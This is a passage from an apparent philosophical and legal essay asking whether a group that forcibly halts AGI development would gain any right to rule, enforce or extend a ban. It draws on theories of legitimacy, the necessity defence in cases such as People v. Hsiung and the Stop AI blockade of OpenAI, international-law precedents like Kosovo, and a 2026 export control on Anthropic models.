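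Some companies may have a duty to give way for other reasons. If a company's training run would probably kill people, the company must abandon it. But it owes this to the people in danger, and it had the same duty before the group existed. A hospital that loses its computing as a side effect of the group's action has no such duty. The group's liberty doesn't settle whether the company or the hospital may resist.

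The last row matters when someone else wants to do the same job. Suppose that in the fourth year of the ban a government sets up its own inspectorate, with different rules, and sends it into laboratories that the group already monitors. If the group had an exclusive right of the kind Simmons describes, it could complain that the government was usurping its place. If it has only a liberty, it can at most complain that the two sets of inspectors will get in each other's way, and the government could make the same complaint about the group.

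### An order to stop a harmless run

The clearest test of authority is an order with no other justification. Suppose a university wants to train a model that forecasts floods. The group's inspectors and the university's critics have read the plans, and everyone knows that the run is harmless, but the group still forbids it.

The group's order does not in itself give the university a reason to comply, though there would usually be other good reasons to do so. If the group knew more than the university about what is dangerous, its order would be evidence of danger, but here everyone already knows the facts. Fear of what the group will do is a good reason to comply, but it would be just as good if the group were a gang. Without these reasons, the university has none left. Legitimate authority might have given it a content-independent reason, like the one drivers have to respect the highway department's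 barrier even when the bridge is sound.

Zhu's *Farewell to Political Obligation* discusses a medical example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person may be justified in knocking out people who have a fatal contagious disease and locking them up, but this doesn't give him a right to rule them. The patients have a reason to stay indoors because they could infect others. A healthy man has no such reason, even if the same person tells him to stay indoors. The flood model is like the healthy man in that it doesn't pose the danger that justifies the restriction.

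The group might defend its order by saying that it can't make exceptions. Perhaps it can measure the size of a training run from outside but can't reliably tell what the run is for, so if it allows one large harmless run, others will disguise dangerous runs as harmless. This could give the university a real reason not to do a run that would be harmless by itself. It is the closest a rescuer comes to content-independence, but the reason still depends on the rule being a good one. If the group could easily check each run, or if nobody was trying to cheat, the reason would disappear even though the order was still in place.

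Even a legitimate authority may pass this test only within limits. Most theorists think that grossly unjust laws bind nobody, and many doubt that any law binds people simply because it is the law. Ordinary citizens may share this doubt. Zhu cites a survey by George Klosko, which found that people strongly believe they are morally required to obey the law, but also expect laws to have a good basis and readily break those that don't. So a government that ordered the university to stop might not pass either. But there are at least some arguments for a content-independent duty to obey a government, such as its citizens' consent, while the fact that the group once did the right thing is no argument for such a duty.

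### Weaker rights to rule

All this assumes the traditional view that a right to rule includes a power to create duties to obey. Several philosophers think this requirement is too strong. If they are right, the group might be able to claim legitimacy without showing that anyone must obey it.

Robert Ladenson makes the simplest proposal. He regards the right to rule as only a "justification right", a right to coerce that gives no one a duty of allegiance or compliance. Christopher Wellman similarly holds that a theory of legitimacy explains why a state may coerce people, and he treats the duty to obey as a separate matter. Simmons mentions both and objects that such notions greatly reduce the difference between showing that a state is justified and showing that it is legitimate.

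The group would gain very little by calling itself legitimate in this sense, since the companies would have no new duties. On Ladenson's view, another group could have the same right to coerce, and so could a government that wanted to replace both groups.

Zhu sympathises with the weaker view but distinguishes being justified in using force on one occasion from having a standing liberty to use it, which counts against the group. When a man in a shopping centre pulls out a knife and attacks people, anyone may disarm him, though nobody had a liberty to coerce him a minute earlier. Conversely, a state normally has a liberty to punish a captured terrorist, but it might not be justified in doing so if his comrades will kill hundreds of people unless it refrains. A justified stop is like disarming the man with the knife, so it doesn't give the group the standing liberty that a decade of licensing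 would need.

Zhu's account of legitimacy has four parts, none of which is a right to obedience. A legitimate state has a liberty to make and apply law. It has a moral power to issue laws that remove its subjects' claim against being coerced by it, and then a liberty to enforce those laws. It also has a claim to be the only one with these rights in its territory. Simmons thinks a duty to obey is needed to explain why subjects shouldn't compete with a legitimate state. Zhu answers that someone who breaks a law competes with the state only in a minor way, and may be free to do so, while setting up a rival system of law is much more serious. In his example, law professors who write a better code than the state's may publish it but may not enforce it.

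The group is in much the same position as the professors. The group's rules for AI research may be wiser than any government's, but the laboratories it regulates are in countries that have governments. If those governments are legitimate in this sense, the group wrongs them by setting up a permanent regime on their territory, even if its first act was a response to an emergency that anyone could have dealt with.

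On this account, the flood model gives a different result for a government than for the group. A legitimate state may enforce some laws that are mistaken or moderately unjust, as long as they don't clearly violate basic liberal ideals. It could therefore be entitled to stop the university's harmless run, although the university would have no duty to obey. A group that had only a justification for stopping dangerous runs would not be entitled to stop this one, because nothing about a harmless run justifies using force against it. The university would have no duty to obey the group either.

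### A power without a duty

On Applbaum's view, legitimacy is a power that falls between a permission to coerce and a right to obedience. A speeding driver may wrong nobody and still can't complain about the fine. In *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, Applbaum (2010) argued only that such a power is coherent, because many philosophers believed that legitimacy by definition included a duty to obey. His 2019 book added a theory of which governments have the power.

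Applbaum thinks his account makes good sense of justified disobedience. On his account, a citizen can be right to break an unjust law that is nonetheless legitimate, and a state can be right to intervene abroad to protect human rights even when this violates legitimate international law. The second example closely resembles the stop. If the group was right to break the laws of the countries where it acted, it doesn't follow that those laws had lost their legitimacy or that the group's rules had replaced them.

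The political philosopher Mikalsen has raised three objections to Applbaum. He argues that nobody can say what legitimacy implies for subjects without first asking what justifies the right to rule, so analysing the concept of legitimacy can't establish the power. He also argues that Applbaum's own theory of legitimate government, on which a people governs itself as a free group, strongly supports a duty to obey. And he thinks the traditional view can explain civil disobedience if other considerations can outweigh the duty to obey.

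In *Legitimacy Revisited*, Applbaum (2024) replies that analysing a concept may have some moral consequences, as long as it doesn't settle open moral questions too early. He accepts that free self-government ordinarily supports a duty to obey, but sees an advantage in a definition that leaves room for people with other moral theories. He finds his own explanation of civil disobedience clearer than one that relies on a merely presumptive duty.

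His concession on the duty to obey matters most in practice. A government that satisfied his theory would usually have both the power and a claim to obedience, so he and Mikalsen would agree about most of what its citizens ought to do. They would also agree that the group has neither the power nor a claim to obedience, because it gives outsiders no part in its decisions.

Applbaum also distinguishes exercising a moral power from justifiably using a causal power. A wedding guest can't marry two people by reading out the registrar's words, because he doesn't hold the position that gives those words their effect. The group has immense causal power and, by assumption, used it justifiably. It can stop the flood model as easily as it stopped the dangerous runs. But it can't revoke the university's permission by announcing that the permission has ended, because, like the guest, it doesn't hold the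 necessary position.

### A right to be left alone

Adams's account of legitimacy, in *Institutional Legitimacy*, is the most favorable to the group. It defines legitimacy as an institution's right to function without coercive interference, rather than as a right to rule. The definition covers churches, companies and golf clubs as well as states. People disagree about which institutions are good, and if everyone interfered with those they disliked, none could function. They therefore need a modest standard for which institutions to leave alone and which they may interfere with.

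On this view, institutions start with a presumption in their favour, because their members are exercising their own freedom to associate. An institution can do some wrong and keep its right to function, just as a person may have a right to do some bad things, but it loses that right if its wrongs are serious enough. Adams thinks that a golf club with racist membership rules keeps its right to function, while the Mafia and the Ku Klux Klan, which use violence to get what they want, have lost theirs. An institution with a morally required goal that only it can achieve has more room for error than a social club.

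This explains the group's first act quite well. An AI company ordinarily has a right to function, but it can forfeit that right by exposing people to a serious risk of death. Adams notes that an institution may lose its protection against one kind of interference while keeping its general right to function. So the group could be entitled to stop a company's dangerous runs without being entitled to close the company or supervise its other research.

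If the group is legitimate in this sense, others would have a duty not to interfere with it by force, a protection that a mere liberty would not give it. But Adams sets a stricter standard for institutions that coerce people who never joined them. Such an institution must at least be necessary for a morally required goal. Preventing extinction is surely such a goal, so the argument would depend on whether the group was still necessary in its sixth year, when governments might be able to do the same job.

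Adams thinks that an institution which coerces people as widely and as often as a modern state does probably needs some moral authority over when it may coerce them. The group would therefore have to settle the question of authority once its rules covered enough of life. He also argues that a state which could function only by using force on a huge scale would be illegitimate, because most citizens of a legitimate state comply willingly. Monitoring all the world's large computers against their owners' wishes sounds more like the illegitimate kind of state. If most laboratories came to comply willingly, the group's position would improve, but the laboratories would still have no duty to obey, since Adams treats that duty as a separate question from legitimacy.

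### Stopping a rival without claiming obedience

Some real proposals to stop AI projects by force involve no claim to a right to rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. In this standoff, if one state aggressively sought sole dominance in AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Every state knows this, so each has a reason not to try.

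In Hohfeld's terms, the doctrine treats each state as having a liberty to stop the others, but not a claim that they let themselves be stopped, so a rival that protects its project breaks no rule. Under the doctrine, nobody issues licences or tells a laboratory which research it may do. The states resemble the two boxers, except that the boxers agreed to the match. Because a state doesn't agree to have its project disabled, each act of disabling one would have to pass the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality to be permissible. Much of the doctrine is also a prediction about what states will do, which doesn't show that they would be right to do it.

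Deterrence may still produce a good deal of compliance. A government that gives up a project because it expects a rival to wreck it behaves much as it would if it accepted the rival's authority. But if the rival can no longer reach the project, a government that was only deterred has no reason to hold back except the danger of the project itself. The group in the example would face the same problem if it lost its strength in the eighth year, unless people had by then found another reason to respect the ban.

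### An order with legal authority and disputed reasons

The US government's action against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was the reverse of the group's stop. The body that gave the order claimed legal authority, and people argued mainly about whether it had used that authority well.

On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June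 after reviewing the national security concerns.

According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said that the directive did not specify what those concerns were. The company obeyed an order whose reasons it had not seen, which is what a content-independent duty would require. Companies also obey to avoid penalties, so its statement is better evidence than its obedience that it recognised such a duty. Anthropic disagreed with the order but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It objected to how the government had used its power but accepted that a government could properly hold such power. A company that received the group's letter could object to the group holding such power at all.

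The administration's reasons for the export controls were disputed from the start. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's vulnerabilities. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very worried about the model and were punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military uses of its technology. Egan (2026), a former State Department adviser, analyzes the controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, whose publisher called them "unprecedented".

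If the officials were sincere but mistaken about the danger, their mistake would not by itself cancel the order, just as drivers can't ignore a bridge closure because it was based on a bad survey. If they acted to punish a critic, the fault is more serious, because the power to protect national security doesn't include the power to retaliate. So a lawful body can also exceed its authority, even when its order happens to make people safer.

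The government's later arrangements have a different weakness, which is secrecy. In August it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner 2026), points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has access to it. This secrecy matters for authority as well as for good administration, because a government uses its power to change people's duties by telling them what has changed. A developer that can't find out what a rule requires may still guess what officials want and act accordingly, but it is then responding to their strength, as it would with the group.

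Simmons would add that a legal power is not necessarily a moral one. If he is right that no existing state has a right to rule most of its subjects, Anthropic's legal duty to withdraw the models became a moral duty only if the company had consented to the government's authority, or if the models were dangerous enough that it should have withdrawn them anyway. A defender of the group could then argue that the group and the Commerce Department have the same moral standing, but they would still differ in what each could do next. Even if the department was wrong about the two models, it could issue another order the following week under laws that Americans can challenge in court and change through Congress, whereas the group would have to justify its next intervention from the beginning, even if it had taken the same models offline for excellent reasons.

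## How law treats necessary acts done without authority

Someone with no official position who breaks the law to prevent a disaster may have to defend the act in court. A hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard will probably escape punishment, but she gains no lasting rights over the cabin. Lawyers call her defence necessity. It resembles the moral test of the same name, which compares an act with the actor's other options, but courts have added conditions that a group stopping AGI development would find very hard to meet.

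### What a defendant has to show

In California, where several of the companies trying to build AGI have their headquarters, judges rather than legislators created the necessity defence. The opinion in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) lists six things for which a defendant must offer evidence:

1. They broke the law to prevent a significant evil.
2. They had no adequate alternative.
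3. They did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. They believed in good faith that the act was necessary.
5. That belief was objectively reasonable.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The trial judge first checks whether there is substantial evidence for all six, and if any is missing, the judge can keep the defence from the jury. Otherwise the jury decides, and the defendant has the burden of proof. All of this happens after the act, and the person who acted never decides whether it was necessary.

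Federal courts use a similar test. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western states, also requires that the defendant reasonably expected the act to prevent the harm. In some cases the defendant must have surrendered to the authorities as soon as it was safe.

The surrender condition appears in prison escape cases. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), a California inmate fled because a group of other prisoners was about to sexually assault her. The appeal court allowed her a limited defence if she could show that she had no time to complain or that earlier complaints had been futile, that she used no force against innocent people, and that she reported to the authorities immediately after reaching safety. An inmate who fled the same attack but did not turn herself in would lose the defence, even though the threat was real.

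If a court accepted that the group in the running example had to stop a dangerous training run, the standard in *Lovercamp* would still require its members to turn themselves in afterwards. Even if the companies were going to start again the next day, the government would by then know about the danger, and it would be for the government to decide about the next run. If officials ignored the evidence and another catastrophe was about to happen, the group might have a new defence for a new act. It could never plead necessity for a ten-year licensing system, because most of what such a system does, such as refusing a permit for a harmless model, does not prevent an emergency.

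Courts also reject the necessity defence when legislators have already made the choice at issue. California courts denied it to someone who hoarded dozens of cats to save them from being put down, because state law expressly allows cat euthanasia. A statute that permitted and regulated AGI development would probably defeat the defence in the same way, even if the legislators had badly underestimated the danger. Under the moral test, by contrast, a mistaken law is only one consideration among others.

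Lawyers have long argued about whether necessity justifies an act, meaning the defendant did the right thing, or only excuses it, meaning the defendant did wrong but isn't to blame. Courts are not careful about the difference. The Ninth Circuit calls necessity an excuse in its title, while the California judges wrote of actions "justified by necessity" but also described the defence as a "public policy decision not to punish" someone who did commit the crime. On either reading, the law against trespass still applies to everyone, including an acquitted defendant, who has no more power to give orders than before.

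### A planned rescue

In April 2026, the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether people can plead necessity for an act they planned long in advance. Wayne Hsiung, a former corporate lawyer, had co-founded the animal rights network Direct Action Everywhere. In July 2016, he and his colleagues began investigating Sunrise Farms, an egg producer with about 800,000 hens. They filmed birds that looked sick or injured and reported them to the sheriff and the district attorney, who did nothing. On 29 May 2018, Hsiung and several hundred activists went to the farm, where some of them entered the barns and took chickens. He carried a law professor's written opinion that necessity would cover rescuing the sick animals. When one of the owners told the activists to leave, Hsiung referred him to the opinion and walked past him.

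A year later, activists entered a duck farm. Hsiung had advised them but stayed outside and led a vigil. In 2023 a jury convicted him of conspiracy and two counts of trespass, and he served about half of a 90-day sentence, according to Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*

The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider necessity for two reasons. She took the defence to cover only harm to humans. She also saw "some inherent conflict" between facing an immediate danger and organising an event to combat it (transcript, Nonhuman Rights Project, *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10*, 2025).

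The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge about the planning, so it didn't decide whether necessity can cover harm to animals. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian to review their footage and trained teams for different tasks, and both events coincided with an animal rights conference. The court thought that people with time for all this were not responding to an emergency. It was also troubled that Hsiung seemed not to have used a lawful option. Under California law, anyone can swear a complaint of animal cruelty before a magistrate, who must then issue a search warrant. Hsiung said he had asked the authorities for help dozens of times, but there was no evidence that he had ever sworn such a complaint.

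Any worldwide stop to AGI development would almost certainly fail the emergency test as this court applied it. Stopping every large training run would take the group months of preparation, and every meeting would be evidence that it had time to do something else.

This seems too strict. People who plan have had time to try lawful methods, but they may have tried them all and failed, and the danger may be just as great. Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, told Roemer that there is an emergency whenever cruelty persists, every lawful avenue has failed and the police refuse to act. On that definition, the race to AGI could be an emergency for years. Courts also disagree with each other. In 2021, Washington's Supreme Court sided with a minister who wanted to plead necessity after blocking trains that carried coal and oil, since he had evidence that his lawful efforts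 against climate change had failed. The California judges said they disagreed with that decision to the extent that it conflicted with their own state's cases.

They also gave a reason for being strict, borrowed from a 1985 opinion about protesters at a nuclear missile plant. The judge accepted that the Boston Tea Party and the Underground Railroad may now look justified or even necessary. But he thought people can judge this only "from a distance", and that anyone who defies the law has to accept the short-term consequences and hope historians will be kind. So a court can refuse the defence to someone who was morally right to act, and admit that it may be doing so.

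The group's members might still avoid some convictions. Although Hsiung had no necessity defence, the Court of Appeal held that the jury should have heard that he honestly thought he had one. Some crimes, including conspiracy, require a specific unlawful intent, and a person who sincerely believes the act is legal may lack that intent. The court therefore reversed two of his convictions and sent them back for a possible retrial. It upheld the third, for refusing to leave the property, because that crime requires no such intent.

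California's attorney general objected that the ruling turns a defendant's private moral code into a defence. The objection has some force, because a group convinced that it was saving the world could easily show sincerity. But the ruling requires good faith, and Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, tells farm owners that a legal opinion written by an animal rights lawyer to reach a chosen result will probably undermine a defendant's claim of good faith. By July 2026, both sides had asked the California Supreme Court to review the case.

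### A chained door at OpenAI

One person has already gone to trial in San Francisco for trying to stop AGI development by direct action. On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. KQED reported that one of them, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, was among those who refused to move.

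Kaufmyn's lawyer sought the necessity defence, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The defence also subpoenaed Altman to testify about the risks of AI, but a judge quashed the subpoena. In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The verdict surprised her because the AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge sentenced her to two weeks in jail and, according to her lawyer, dismissed the business interference charge on free speech grounds. Democracy Now! interviewed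 her in jail in August and described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

Her protest took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, and the police cut the chain. Locking an office door doesn't stop OpenAI's training runs, let alone another company's. Under the federal test, a defendant must have reasonably expected the act to prevent the harm, and nobody could have expected a chain on one building to do that.

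Protesters usually reply that they expect to change minds, and Reichstadter said that the blockades had drawn attention around the world. Federal courts in the western states have rejected that argument since 1991, when the Ninth Circuit decided *United States v. Schoon*. Protesters against American policy in El Salvador had disrupted a tax office in Tucson, and the court held that necessity never covers indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they object to. It reasoned that disrupting the office could not by itself change the policy, and that the protesters could always have petitioned Congress instead.

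The group in the running example would do better on causation, because its act does stop the runs, but worse on several other conditions. Kaufmyn's protest endangered hardly anyone, whereas a worldwide stop could cause millions of deaths and might start a war. The sixth condition is a problem for any group that follows MIRI's 2017 plan, in which a careful project builds its own AGI to end the danger. If that project made its rivals race harder, as Critch fears, a court could find that it had substantially contributed to the emergency.

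The group would also have to show that it had no lawful alternative, and more such alternatives exist now than when Kaufmyn sat down in front of the doors. ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, briefs lawmakers on the danger. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

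The suit hurts anyone who wants to plead necessity now, since it asks a court to do lawfully what they say only force can do. It may not hurt them for long, because if the court dismisses it, the group can say that it tried the courts. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, which appeared before the suit, doubted that such a case could get far. Even if the nonprofits win, an order against five American companies won't stop a laboratory in China, so the suit is at best an alternative to part of what the group did. But Hsiung's unused complaint shows that a court may expect defendants to have tried even the options they thought hopeless.

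### When a state pleads necessity

Governments can also plead necessity. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility, which cover the consequences when a state breaks its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals rely on them heavily.

Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the obligation itself excludes it or if the state contributed to the situation. Under Article 26, necessity can never excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition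 of genocide or aggression.

The commission's commentary includes an example that looks much like a justified stop. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to spill its cargo. After other methods had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It described the danger but offered no legal theory, and no government protested. The bombing did not give Britain control of shipping off its coast. Coastal states' general power to act against such wrecks on the high seas came from a convention agreed two years later, and it belonged to every state that joined.

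A private group can't use Article 25, which concerns the obligations of states. If a government had carried out the worldwide stop, its hardest problem might be showing that the peril was imminent. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, because it feared for its water supply and wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain. The court added that a distant peril can count as imminent if its distance makes it no less certain and inevitable, and that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

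A 10% chance of extinction is neither certain nor inevitable, so a government could pass the moral test of proportionality easily and still lose on this ground. The International Law Commission's commentary is slightly more lenient, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. No international court has had to decide whether strong evidence of a 10% chance meets that standard. The United States or China would face a further difficulty, since their own laboratories did much to create the danger.

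Under Article 27, a state that successfully pleads necessity must comply with its obligation again as soon as the necessity has passed. The article leaves open whether the state must compensate those who lost by its act. Two arbitration tribunals reached different conclusions about Argentina's economic collapse in the early 2000s, after American investors sued because the government had broken promises about the prices that gas companies could charge. In 2005 the tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* rejected the plea, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. It added that even a valid plea would not have removed the duty to compensate. In 2006 the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina*, relying mainly on a clause in the investment treaty, accepted that there had been a state of necessity from December 2001 to April 2003. It made the investors bear their own losses for those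 months and held Argentina liable for the rest.

The second tribunal's dates matter most for a ten-year ban. The tribunal identified the month in which Argentina's emergency ended, and from then on Argentina was bound as before. A government that had stopped AGI development would similarly be bound again once others could control the danger, perhaps in the ban's fourth year, even if it thought its own inspectors would do the job better.

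### Kosovo: "illegal but legitimate"

Article 25 is poorly suited to war. The commission explained that it did not intend the plea to settle when states may use force, which the UN Charter already regulates. Belgium still raised the plea as a fallback argument in 1999, when Yugoslavia sued it over NATO's bombing campaign. The International Court of Justice eventually found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the argument. The best-known verdict on the war came from a different commission, which had no legal power.

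Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. Serbia had taken away most of its autonomy in 1989. By 1998, Serbian and Yugoslav forces were fighting an Albanian guerrilla army and driving civilians out of their villages. The UN Security Council passed resolutions that autumn demanding an end to the violence, but none authorised force, and Russia and China were expected to veto any that did. Peace talks in France failed early the next year, and on 24 March 1999 NATO began to bomb Yugoslavia without the Council's approval. Two days later, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that the bombing stop, and the Council rejected it by twelve votes to three.

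During the 78-day campaign, Yugoslav forces greatly increased their attacks on Albanians, and more than 800,000 people fled or were forced out of Kosovo. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. In June, Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces, and most of the refugees soon went home.

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister, published its report in 2000. It concluded that NATO's 1999 intervention was "illegal but legitimate". The intervention was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it justified because diplomacy had been exhausted and it had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

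Both reasons concern whether the act was permissible. The first is a version of the necessity test and the second is about good results, so "legitimate" here means morally justified. The commission did not claim that NATO had a right to govern Kosovo or that anyone there had to obey it. A British House of Commons committee, reporting the same year, avoided the ambiguous word and found the action of doubtful legality but morally justified.

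The second reason also depends on how things turned out. On the first day of bombing, NATO could not have cited the liberation of Kosovo, and for most of the campaign Kosovo's Albanians were worse off than before. A group that stopped AGI development would be in a weaker position than NATO even afterwards, because preventing a catastrophe produces no visible result comparable to the refugees' return.

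Some lawyers who sympathised with NATO worried about what its example would encourage. Bruno Simma, a German international lawyer, wrote in 1999 that only "a thin red line" separated NATO's threats of force from legality. He still urged that such action remain a rare exception, because a rule letting states use force whenever they thought the cause good enough would be worse than an occasional illegal act. The same concern applies to a group that stops AGI development and then defends its act as a model for others.

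On 10 June 1999, the day NATO suspended the bombing, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. The resolution authorised the UN secretary-general to set up a civil administration for Kosovo and separately authorised member states to send a security force, in which NATO had a large part. The following month, the UN mission issued a regulation giving itself all legislative and executive authority in Kosovo, including the administration of the courts. NATO, which had won the war, got no power to make laws or appoint judges. If its troops had taken over the province on their own, they would have been subject to the law of occupation, which limits what an army may do in territory it holds.

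The mission's legal authority came from the Council's powers under the UN Charter, and Yugoslavia had accepted the arrangement. The Council did not endorse the bombing or treat it as the source of anyone's right to govern. Even the NATO soldiers in Kosovo were there under the resolution, and non-NATO states could join the force on the same terms, as Russia did.

The separation was less clean in practice. Yugoslavia accepted the terms while NATO was bombing it. Three NATO members had permanent seats on the Council, so governments that had bypassed it in March helped write the resolution in June. The resolution set up the mission for an initial twelve months, but the mission was to continue after that unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could keep it going with a veto. It was still there a quarter of a century later, long after Kosovo declared independence in 2008.

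## Whether the actor may enforce, sustain or extend the ban

The group that stopped AGI development has a justification only for its first act, which concerned certain training runs on a certain day. It has no continuing authorization like the Security Council resolution that covered the UN mission in Kosovo for as long as it stayed. Over the next ten years, the group also enforces the ban against people who break it, keeps it in place as the emergency recedes, and extends it to research that nobody was doing when the ban began. Each of these needs its own justification, and the group could be justified in enforcing the ban but not in extending it.

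### Stopping a run and punishing its makers

Suppose that in the third year a company secretly starts a training run like the ones the group stopped. The best-known argument that the group may end it comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke imagines people living without a government, in a "state of nature", where morality still forbids them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. He argues that this moral law would be pointless if nobody could enforce it, and that because nobody in a state of nature ranks above anyone else, if one person may enforce it, everyone may.

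Locke expected readers to find this strange, so he challenged them to explain how a king can punish a foreigner for a crime in his kingdom. The foreigner never accepted the kingdom's laws, and its legislature has no authority over him. Locke thought the king must be using a right that every human being has.

If Locke is right, the group doesn't need a mandate to end the secret run, but neither do the company's own engineers, a rival laboratory or the government of Portugal. Any of them may also restrain the group if it starts harming innocent people.

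Locke also thought that people who form a political society give up their right to punish to that society, and keep only a right to defend themselves when the law can't act in time. Since the group's members are presumably citizens of some country, a follower of Locke could allow them the first stop, when there was no time to ask anyone, and still object to years of private enforcement in countries with working courts. The group's best reply is that no court has jurisdiction over every laboratory. Locke says that independent rulers are in a state of nature with one another, as are a Swiss and an American Indian who strike a bargain in the woods. But a laboratory in China is under a government, and the group has no need to end a dangerous run when that government can and will do so.

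Whether the group may fine the company or lock up its chief executive after ending the secret run is a separate question, because the danger from that run is over. Locke accepts only two reasons for harming a wrongdoer, "reparation and restraint", and restraint includes deterring others. Reparation belongs to the person who suffered the damage, although others may help them collect it. The group could therefore punish the executive as a deterrent, but it couldn't collect fines to pay for its inspectors. Locke says that a traveller may kill a thief who attacks him on the highway but may not take the thief's money and let him go, because that would be robbery.

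Most people today would find punishment by the group much harder to accept than Locke did. While the group has to show that the run is dangerous to justify ending it, it can't justify punishing the people behind it without showing that they are guilty. An engineer who made an honest mistake about a model's abilities may have to accept losing the run, but she does not deserve prison. Deterrence can't replace proof of guilt, since punishing innocent people might also deter others.

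### Unreliable enforcers

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from Locke's right and considers what happens when people use it badly. Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, imagines a man who decides whether others are guilty by consulting tea leaves. Nozick argues that anyone may stop the man, even if he does this only once every ten years and frightens nobody. He also argues that people have a right to see enough information to tell whether a procedure for judging them is reliable and fair, and that they may resist the procedure if they can't.

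Nozick goes further and says that an unreliable enforcer acts wrongly even when he happens to catch the right person. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition held, he may not do it until he has checked the condition from the best position he can feasibly reach. For the group, the condition is that the run is dangerous. If it punishes a company on an anonymous tip it could have checked, it acts wrongly even if the tip was true.

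Nozick was writing about punishment, which can nearly always wait, but stopping a run that may be about to kill people often can't. Even the best feasible check may then be a poor one. So the group may sometimes stop a run on evidence that would not be good enough to punish anyone.

The group has a reason to hide how it detects dangerous runs, since publishing its methods would help people evade detection. But on Nozick's view, a company that can't find out how the group reaches its decisions has a right to resist them. Similarly, a laboratory that hides what it is training leaves outsiders unable to tell whether they are safe. Nozick lets an agency protect its clients from an unknown procedure while it promptly investigates, provided that it pays for the delay if the procedure turns out to be reliable. Pausing a secret run on those terms would be easier to defend than shutting it down outright.

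Nozick thinks people may forbid only procedures much riskier than their own, because every procedure looks slightly too risky to somebody. The group would therefore also have to leave a government's inspectors alone if they made only a few more mistakes than its own. He admits he has no solution if each side thinks its own method reliable and the other's very dangerous. Telling them to agree on a procedure won't help, since each would rather fight than accept the wrong result. A group and a government that disagreed about whether a certain model could escape human control might well be in that position.

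In practice one enforcer usually becomes dominant. Nozick imagines people in a state of nature paying private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates the area. It claims no right that others lack, and it grants that anyone may act against a faulty procedure. But because it is the strongest, only its judgement about which procedures are faulty has any effect. Nozick calls this a *de facto* monopoly because it comes from strength and not from a grant of exclusive rights. Similarly, the group enforcing the ban could sincerely agree that every government may stop dangerous runs, and may also stop the group from ending harmless ones, but only the group's judgement would have any effect.

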